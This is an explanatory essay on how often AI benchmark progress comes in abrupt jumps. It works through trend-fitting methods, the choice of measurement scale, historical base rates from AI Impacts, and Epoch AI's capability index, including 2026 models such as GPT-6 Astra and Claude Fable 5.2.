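# How often AI benchmark progress comes in abrupt jumps

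## What counts as a jump, and why the scale matters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Researchers plot these scores against release dates to see how fast models are improving. A model is state of the art on release if it scores higher than every earlier model. Most models on such a plot are not, so analysts often draw a line, called the frontier, through only those that are.

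A benchmark's frontier can rise only until saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language benchmarks to test whether the gap was larger than the error expected from a limited number of questions. It found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. Its index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may instead show what the paper calls stagnation, where the top models cluster well below a perfect score. Unlike a saturated benchmark, a stagnant one still has room to show a large gain, and it can start to separate models again when developers change how they build them.

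A jump in the strict sense is a one-off gain well above what the earlier trend predicted, after which progress may continue at the old rate. People also use the word for a speed-up, which is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or a steeper trend line. Only later releases can show which has happened, because the lead over the old trend stays the same size after a jump but keeps growing after a speed-up. One event can bring both. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

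The third meaning compares models by size instead of by date. Size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. An emergent ability need not produce a jump over time. If developers raise training compute a little with each release, scores that rise steeply with compute can take several years to climb. Scores that rise smoothly with compute can also jump over time if one developer suddenly trains a far larger model.

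### Measuring the size of a jump

Analysts often state the size of a jump in years ahead of trend: the time the earlier trend would have needed to cover the excess gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by a group that studied past technologies for clues about AI, sets out the calculation. As a formula:

Years ahead of trend = (new score − score predicted by the old trend) ÷ old yearly rate

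The group gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new development takes it to 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20% in the first year, 30% in the second, 40% in the third and 70% in the fourth. At the earlier rate of 10 points a year, the score would have been 50% in the fourth year and would not have reached 70% until the sixth. The fourth-year score is therefore (70 − 50) ÷ 10 = 2 years ahead of trend.

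A straight line fitted to percentage scores can eventually predict impossible ones, though. If it starts at 20% and rises 10 points a year, it reaches 100% after eight years and 110% after nine. Equal gains in points also differ in how much they reduce errors. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. A common remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit and stretch the scale at both ends, so the step from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20 and the step from 90% to 95% as 0.75.

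| Year | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 2 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.85 |

A straight line fitted to the first three log-odds rises by 0.49 a year and predicts 0.10 for the fourth year, which corresponds to a score of about 52.5%. The new score is therefore (0.85 − 0.10) ÷ 0.49, or about 1.5 years ahead of trend. The jump is a quarter smaller on this scale, although the scores are the same. The old trend started at 20%, where each percentage point adds more to the log-odds than it does near 50%, so the trend is steeper on this scale and would cover the excess in less time.

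Log-odds help only if the real limits on scores are 0% and 100%, which is often not the case. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions lower the highest achievable score. Epoch AI therefore rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score as one. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% across its three lower tiers. If this limits scores to 57%, a raw score of 50% is 88% of what a model could achieve, and rescaling changes its log-odds from 0 to about 2.

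The years-ahead figure also ignores how noisy the old trend was. A second common test accounts for noise with a prediction interval, the range in which the next observation should fall with a stated probability if the trend continues. For the invented benchmark, the 90% interval, calculated on log-odds and converted back to percentages, runs from about 41% to 64%, so 70% lies outside it. If the second year's score had been 35% instead of 30%, the three earlier scores would no longer lie close to a line, and with so few of them the interval would widen to between 8% and 94%, which includes 70%. The size of the jump by AI Impacts' method would not change, because that method takes the yearly rate from only the first and last points of the old trend. To account for noise, an AI Impacts researcher judged each large gain individually and marked it "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established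 trend.

### Choices that change the verdict

Whether a change counts as a jump depends on several choices the analyst makes, including the scale and the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts eleven jumps of ten years' progress or more in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships if the earlier trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line.

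The period used to fit the trend can matter even more. If the invented benchmark had two earlier years, with scores of 18% and 19%, average progress over all five years before the leap would be only 5.5 points a year, and the 70% score would be about 4.5 years ahead of trend. An analyst who thinks a faster era began at 20% would exclude those two years and still put the leap 2 years ahead. AI Impacts left such decisions to researchers, who usually recognised a faster era only after two surprising gains in a row.

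AI Impacts recorded jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend and called those of a hundred years large. These thresholds suit cathedrals and sailing ships, but few AI benchmarks stay useful for close to ten years. To be ten years ahead of trend on the invented benchmark, a model would need to score 150% if the trend is measured in percentage points, or about 99.3% if it is measured in log-odds. A ten-year threshold will therefore find almost no jumps on short-lived benchmarks, however uneven the progress.

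Prediction intervals set a much lower bar for a jump. Epoch AI, using data to 1 September 2026, published a 90% interval for the next record on its combined index of AI capability. For 3 December 2026, the trend was about 169 points and the interval ran from 165 to 175. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a model has to be only about five months ahead of trend to score above the interval. But even if nothing unusual is happening, about one new record in twenty should exceed the upper end by chance.

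Analysts must also choose whether to fit the trend to frontier models or to all models. A line through every release includes small, cheap models not built to break records, so an ordinary flagship looks like a leap against it. On the same index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, roughly 16 points more than LLaMA-65B, which Meta had released eighteen days earlier. That gap is between two developers' models and doesn't measure progress over those eighteen days. A line through frontier models avoids this mistake but rests on few observations. Epoch AI had ten records for its earlier trend and thirteen for the later one. Records are also partly luck, because a model whose score happens to be a little too high is more likely to set one.

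Gaps between releases can also make steady progress look like a jump. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, no model set a new record on Epoch AI's index. If the underlying technology gains 10 points a year and nobody releases a record-breaking model for three years, the next record will be 30 points above the last. The formula counts that as zero years ahead of the trend, because the trend predicted those 30 points. AI Impacts accepted that even a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once would not count as a jump. This is sensible if work continued steadily in private, but if the field was stuck until a single discovery, the formula will miss something that most people would call a jump.

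### The objection that there is no good y-axis

All these calculations subtract one score from another, which makes sense only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argued that this isn't true of most benchmarks. Designers choose and weight the tasks largely by judgement, and if many tasks happen to be about equally difficult, a small improvement at that level raises the score a lot. Her example is a 20-point rise on FrontierMath, which means solving 60 more problems out of 300. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model became much better at mathematics or acquired one skill that 60 similar problems all required.

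Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the argument to every common measure of AI and concluded that capability has "no good y-axis". He wants a scale like Celsius, on which one more unit is always the same amount more. A test score is a proxy for a skill, such as answering maths questions, which is itself a proxy for what people care about, such as being good at maths. Even if both connections are loose, someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But we could conclude that they are 50% better only if both connections were almost exact.

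Lewis argues that pooling many benchmarks does not solve the problem. Epoch AI describes its combined index as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The statistical model behind the index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability except near a benchmark's limits. Lewis attributes the equal steps to this assumption. Curves of other shapes fit the data about as well, and if each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models. He grants that swapping one standard curve for another would not change the broad picture much.

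Lizka and Lewis disagree about time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Lizka is more comfortable with this measure because minutes are real units. Lewis points to Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6, with 719. In minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings. Using real units therefore doesn't settle whether progress in capability should be counted in minutes or in doublings.

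Stretching the scale can't change which of two scores is higher, so rankings stay the same. They still need some care, because Lizka notes that one model may solve fewer of the easier FrontierMath problems than another but more of the hardest.

Comparisons with a past trend depend only partly on the choice of scale. The years-ahead figure is a ratio of two differences, so changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect it, but a nonlinear change of scale can. For example, relabelling the scores 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% as 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps their order but removes the jump. That relabelling would even be reasonable if 30 of the benchmark's 100 questions were near-copies of one another. So "2 years ahead" means that anyone who had extended the percentages in a straight line would have expected 70% two years later, and it is not a fixed property of the new model. The figure is useful if the analyst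 declared the scale in advance, and more useful if a second plausible scale gives a similar answer. For the invented benchmark, raw percentages and log-odds both show a jump and differ only in its size.

Some readers of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* defended trend lines in a similar way. One suggested that if progress has followed a straight line on a warped scale so far, the line may still predict the next point, whatever the units mean. That seems right as long as the way of measuring ability stays the same. Lewis doubts that it has. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new reasoning models are good at. He suspects that this explains some of the speed-up that analysts date to 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

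Another reader proposed treating each benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models and rating the models like chess players, by who beats whom. The resulting scale has a clear meaning, the odds that one model outscores another, but it discards the margin of each win, which is much of the information needed to find jumps. Lewis adds that a model that beats another on coding tests 999 times in 1,000 is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

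A benchmark score that arrives two years early does not justify saying that AI's "true" capability advanced by two years, or that one release was twice the advance of another. Lewis does allow that people can roughly order some very unequal gaps without a scale, as when they judge the United States to be further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. Arguing that a particular model was a great step forward in that looser sense requires looking beyond the total score to which problems the model newly solves, how its work compares side by side with its predecessor's, or what customers will pay for the difference.

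## How often jumps have been found when people counted them

AI Impacts counted jumps across the history of technology, and only a little of its count concerns AI. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised the group's findings on 37 trends, from the height of the tallest structures to the warmest superconductors. Ten events, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, clearly broke with an established trend and each delivered more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. Another five clear breaks each delivered between ten and a hundred years' progress. A further 48 events ran at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier trends were so unclear that Grace did not find these departures clearly remarkable.

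The rate depends on whether one counts trends or data points. AI Impacts' fuller tally lists 38 trends, and 12 of them (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. In an average trend, only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. The share of trends is more useful for estimating whether a technology will ever jump, and the share of data points for estimating whether the next record will be a jump. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they suspected had jumps. AI Impacts calls its result a "loose upper bound".

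The group also leaves out one kind of leap. When a quantity first rises from zero, the old rate was zero, so the years-ahead formula gives infinity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such beginnings separately and describes the base rate of large jumps in ongoing trends as low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

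Some of the ten largest jumps had gradual causes. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph was a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

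AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI cases. One was the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and helped start the deep learning boom. The chess result is better evidence because it covers 34 years, while AI Impacts had only two years of contest results from before AlexNet.

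### The dispute over the base rate

A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading mostly the Wikipedia article on each, the contributor judged that progress had jumped in 19, might have jumped in 13 and probably had not jumped in 18. The contributor rated 12 of the jumps (24% of the list) as "big", including those in aviation, radar and transistors, and guessed that a third of these 12 would still count under scrutiny as strict as AI Impacts'. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

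A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation compared the two lists. AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, clear jumps in three. That is slightly more than the contributor's guess of one third, but eight cases are too few to settle the true rate. The commenter suspected the true rate was lower, because a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies and is likely to include a jump somewhere. The contributor checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

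The contributor later objected in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* that its participants kept citing a base rate of 5% when the survey's rate for big jumps was much higher. Much of that gap may come from definitions, since the survey's 24% rests on quick judgements of what was big. The contributor's own estimate for large and clear jumps was 8%, which is not far from 5%.

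Commenters on the survey also argued about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the largest earlier model. Several thought it had roughly followed the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One replied that it could still have been a jump in something else that matters, such as writing code. Another commenter imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest existing project cost about $100 million, and estimated that it would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend in training compute. Such a project would have fallen short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so the lack of ten-year jumps in AI is weak evidence against leaps that people would care about.

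### Counts across AI benchmarks

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public archive of published scores. Most benchmarks had too few results to show a pattern, so the team kept only those with at least five entries on the record curve over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which had several scoring rules. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape.

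| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Late bursts were therefore common, appearing in 22% of curves. But the team did not compare each burst with what the earlier trend predicted or set a minimum size, so 22% is not the frequency of jumps in the strict sense. Gaps in the archive probably inflate the figure. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of 20 benchmarks that Papers With Code held only about a third of record-setting results, and a missing record can make two modest steps look like one large one. A flat stretch can also mean that researchers had lost interest in a benchmark for a while. The five-entry minimum could lower the figure, because it excludes any benchmark that a single model nearly solved at its first attempt.

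The team also calculated how much each record contributed to a benchmark's total progress:

Relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

On language tasks these shares were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language models improved quickly in those years, while scores on their benchmarks could still rise. Across both fields, the team found few regular patterns and concluded that progress was prone to unexpected bursts. The data end in mid-2021, and most of the benchmarks that developers now report were created after that.

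In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks, mainly to see who sets new records. Groups that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and returned to the same benchmark repeatedly were more likely to set them. The researchers warn against extending their results to other benchmarks. A new record is also not necessarily ahead of trend.

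No one appears to have published a count of above-trend gains across the benchmarks now used for language models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest, with data on 24 benchmarks and eight leading developers. It measures how many months pass before a developer beats its own best score, so a gain of one point counts the same as a gain of thirty.

### How an S-curve can pass for a jump

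Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to recent frontier scores on each of five benchmarks. An S-curve rises slowly at first, steepens and then levels off towards a ceiling. He chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so a lower value is better.

| Benchmark | Subject | Frontier scores | AIC, better S-curve | AIC, straight line |
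|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 |

An S-curve fits better on three benchmarks and a straight line on two. By a common rule of thumb, differences in fit below about 2 mean little. Only MATH and GPQA Diamond show a wide difference, and one favors the S-curve while the other favors the straight line. Each S-curve has four parameters, which is a lot for seven to ten data points, and the one chosen for HumanEval levels off at an impossible 104%. Krakauer did not test whether any single record was ahead of trend, so his fits don't rule out jumps.

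Steady progress along an S-curve can look like a jump. If a benchmark score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by exactly 1 every year, the next scores are about 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. Someone who draws a straight line from the first score to the third expects about 40% in the fourth year and sees 51%, which is a year ahead of that line but exactly on trend in log-odds. Two years later, the yearly gain has shrunk to 15 points, and the same person might conclude that progress is slowing.

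SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, seems to have followed such a curve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fits a steady trend to its scores from October 2024 to July 2026, in which the odds of solving a problem grow about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model family that started at 29% would reach 71% in a year, while one that started at 96% would reach only about 99%.

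Even so, the steep middle of the curve cannot explain every large gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains of 48.9 points on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. If the odds of success grow 5.8-fold a year, a score can rise by at most 41 points in a year. A gain of 67.3 points requires the odds to grow at least 26-fold, whatever the starting score. Still, it is hard to call this a jump, because SWE-bench was only released in October 2023 and had almost no earlier trend to exceed. New benchmarks often have this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models now move from very low to very high scores so quickly that a single benchmark shows little of the long-run trend.

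### GPT-6 Astra and the Think Fast forecast

One large surprise in 2026 was about what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Researchers measured this with a version of METR's time horizon in which the model must answer immediately. They estimated the horizon by fitting a falling S-curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

*Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast this measure. Its median prediction was that the measure could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by 2030. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. In September 2026 the same researchers tested its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning that the test forbids.) The UK AI Security Institute had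 estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

That range depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would do on longer tasks, because it had nearly saturated the tests. It scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and few of the tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that began at 13 minutes and extended past the longest tasks in the set. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes.

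One reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* rejected the imaginary zeros, saying a 60% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would not be surprising. This reader doubted that Astra had a well-defined horizon and would say only that it was probably "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The researchers replied that Astra still did badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail at longer versions of them.

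Even 8 minutes is more than the forecast for 2028. If the two forecasts refer to the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, and the horizon grows by a constant percentage in between, it should reach 8 minutes in early 2028 and 19 minutes in spring 2029. That puts Astra between one and a half and nearly three years ahead of the forecast. But the earlier estimates were also very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 ran from under a minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range the researchers think likely for Astra.

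The raw scores are better evidence of a large advance, although the researchers used slightly different instructions and sampling for Astra and GPT-5.5. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 points higher on average. The gains varied widely, with scores rising from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. One model isn't enough to tell whether this was a jump or the start of faster progress.

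### Why records usually rise in small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also worked on algorithm theory, argued on LessWrong that large leaps are rare even in small fields of algorithm research, and that researchers usually find a fairly good method quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for roughly 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts found a similar share for large, clear jumps, 16% in an average trend, but it studied trends chosen because they looked likely to jump. The person Christiano was debating had pointed to sorting algorithms, some of which are vastly faster than others, but conceded that performance advances more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into a better result takes money, work and further ideas.

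Competition for records may make benchmark progress even smoother. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the training of neural networks. Removing it would badly damage later image-recognition models, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspected that the researchers stopped improving their system once they held the record. If so, the size of a new record partly reflects how much effort was needed to publish, and a major invention can look like a minor step. He cautiously concluded that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to a future in which investment is much higher and researchers have different incentives.

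Developers also try new methods on small models first. A LessWrong commenter who thought progress was usually incremental gave the example of reasoning models, which OpenAI had prototyped by November 2023, long before it released one. The commenter noted that companies do large training runs only occasionally, which can make public progress jumpier. The commenter still gave about a 10% chance that very powerful AI will come from a big algorithmic breakthrough made within a month.

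None of these explanations rules out a later jump. One reader of Greenblatt's post accepted that chasing records adds intermediate points to the curve, but saw no reason to expect this to make the last steps before AGI smoother. Another thought the chance of a jump depended on how mature the technology was. The first aeroplanes that could fly more than a few kilometres were a leap, whereas airliners now improve modestly from year to year. If AI is already mature and mainly needs larger models, a jump would require something else to change suddenly, such as how much companies spend. Someone suggested in reply that researchers might still have overlooked a simple and powerful idea, but granted that well-funded fields seem to search for such ideas efficiently.

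## Jump or speed-up: what Epoch AI's combined index shows

Because single benchmarks saturate so quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places many of them on one scale, which runs from early 2023 to the present. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from a large table of results. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests they took overlap enough. The estimate ignores release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The scale is arbitrary,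 and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slopes help to explain why single benchmarks so often seem to jump. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Both increases reflect the same 10-point gain in capability on the combined scale, although what counts as an equal step on that scale depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

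### Two lines that meet, and two that don't

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set records. Its researchers fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the join and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record rose by 8.3 points a year, and after it by 15.5. When they refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one fell between 1.3 and 3.1 in 90% of them. Two lines scored better than one on the AIC in about 90% of resamples, and in about 80% on a measure that penalises extra parameters more.

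A trend fitted with lines that have to meet can show a speed-up but not a jump. If capability did jump, the fitted trend has to start bending before the jump happened, which may be why the estimated date of the speed-up is so early. The 90% range for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI dropped the requirement that the lines meet. It compared eight candidates: a single straight line, a line with up to one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time, the most extreme of which was a hyperbola. It fitted each candidate to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the candidate's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

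The separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI bases its finding of both a jump and a speed-up on this result. But on each measure alone, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well. A smooth curve contains no jump, so the evidence for a jump is that the separate lines did best across three measures, which overlap in the skills they test.

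The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no break, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. It also treats "reasoning" as a loose label, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

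### How large the 2024 jump was

Epoch AI updated the two separate lines with data to 1 September 2026. The record rises by 6.4 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14.2 among reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, so a fit that requires them to meet will tend to date the change months before any reasoning model came out.

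The table compares four releases with the trend before each one. The first two rows use the non-reasoning line, and the last two use the reasoning line.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend | 90% prediction interval | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 127.3 to 137.7 | 8 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129.0 to 139.2 | 16 months |
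| GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | Under 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 5 months |

On this test, o1-mini was unusually good but still within the range predicted from the old trend. Only o1, three months later, was clearly outside it. Sixteen months is a large lead for AI, but it is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

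The speed-up is less robust than the jump because it depends heavily on one model, GPT-4. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the record then barely moved for almost a year. A line fitted to the other nine records, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 10.8 points a year, and all nine scores lie within a point of it. Compared with that line, reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast, instead of 2.2 times. The gap in September 2024 is still 4.9 points, but at the new line's faster rate that equals five or six months of progress instead of nine, and o1 was about eight months ahead instead of sixteen.

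No starting point is obviously right. Epoch AI's earlier dataset puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022, so the record rose by about 7 points in the year to GPT-4, hardly at all in the next year, and by 11 points in the year after that, even excluding reasoning models. Treating the flat year as normal makes 2024 look like a dramatic speed-up, while treating it as a lull makes 2024 look like a recovery, followed by a jump of about 5 points and a modest further speed-up. The second reading, which measures against the 2024 records, seems better, but it relies on leaving out GPT-4 after seeing the data.

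Nothing comparable happened over the next year and a half. Among the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, the largest step was the 6 points from o1-mini to o1, or about five months of progress at the new rate. The trend would have gained 3.7 points in the 96 days between those two releases, so the step was only 2.3 points larger than expected. No record was more than 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress, above the trend line for reasoning models. However, the line was fitted to those 13 models, so they were bound to lie fairly close to it.

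### Testing the trend on newer models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are a fairer test because both came out after Epoch AI had set the trend line. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, covered Astra's launch in its issue for 2 and 3 September, and later that month Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI of 166, a record but less than a point above the trend.

A model can be well ahead in one field without causing a jump in the combined index. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the combined one. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was 3 points below Claude Fable 5.1's score. The large gains Astra made when answering without written reasoning also barely show up in the combined index.

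Fable 5.2 came closer to a jump. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it scored 174, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. The upper limit for that day was 173.9, so the unrounded score could be above or below it.

Epoch AI had also changed its method five days before Fable 5.2 came out. The new Bayesian version produces a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average, but Astra's published score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. New benchmark results may explain part of Astra's increase, since Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data.

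This makes it misleading to compare the November scores with the September line. Astra's November score of 169 would appear three months ahead of trend, although its original score was almost exactly on trend. If the changes also added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, its equivalent on the September scale is 171, which is about two and a half months ahead and well inside the interval. If they added nothing, it is five months ahead. Comparing the two models on the new scale avoids this problem. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than Astra about 67 days later, and the trend would have risen 2.6 points in that time. That is a big step, but slightly smaller than the one from o1-mini to o1.

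### How soon a speed-up would show

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposed using the combined scale to detect rapid accelerations, such as one that might follow if AI began to automate AI research. Epoch AI's published interval gives a rough idea of how long detection would take. If the rate of progress had doubled on 9 June 2026, the last day covered by the fitted line, the new trend would rise above the old one by about 14 points a year. The interval's upper limit starts 5 points above the old trend and slowly moves further from it, so a typical new record would not exceed the limit until about five months later, in early November.

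Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly what such a doubling predicts for its release date, 173.8. But Astra's 166 was nearly 3 points below the faster line, and the change of method could explain much of Fable 5.2's lead. Bogaart and colleagues mention the debate about AI speeding up AI research and caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

False alarms are the other difficulty. Reasoning models have set about seven records a year. If each record has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the upper limit by luck, and the chances are independent, there is a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of steady progress. Waiting for two surprising records in a row would cut this to less than 2%, but would lengthen the delay. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an error in the fitted line affects every later comparison.

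### OpenAI and Anthropic separately

The frontier includes models from several companies, so a change at one company can look like a change across the whole field. Epoch AI's September scores suggest that the rate of progress changed at different times for OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's best score rose by only about 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated GPT-4o in August 2024. Nineteen weeks later, in December 2024, o1 scored nearly 14 points higher. The best score then rose by about 14 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI therefore had a very clear jump, followed by a faster trend than before.

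Anthropic's scores show no such break in 2024. They rose by an average of 12.8 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and each new company record was within 2 points of a straight line between those two models. That period includes Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was already improving at close to the speed that the frontier reached later, so part of the frontier's jump may have been OpenAI ending a slow stretch of its own.

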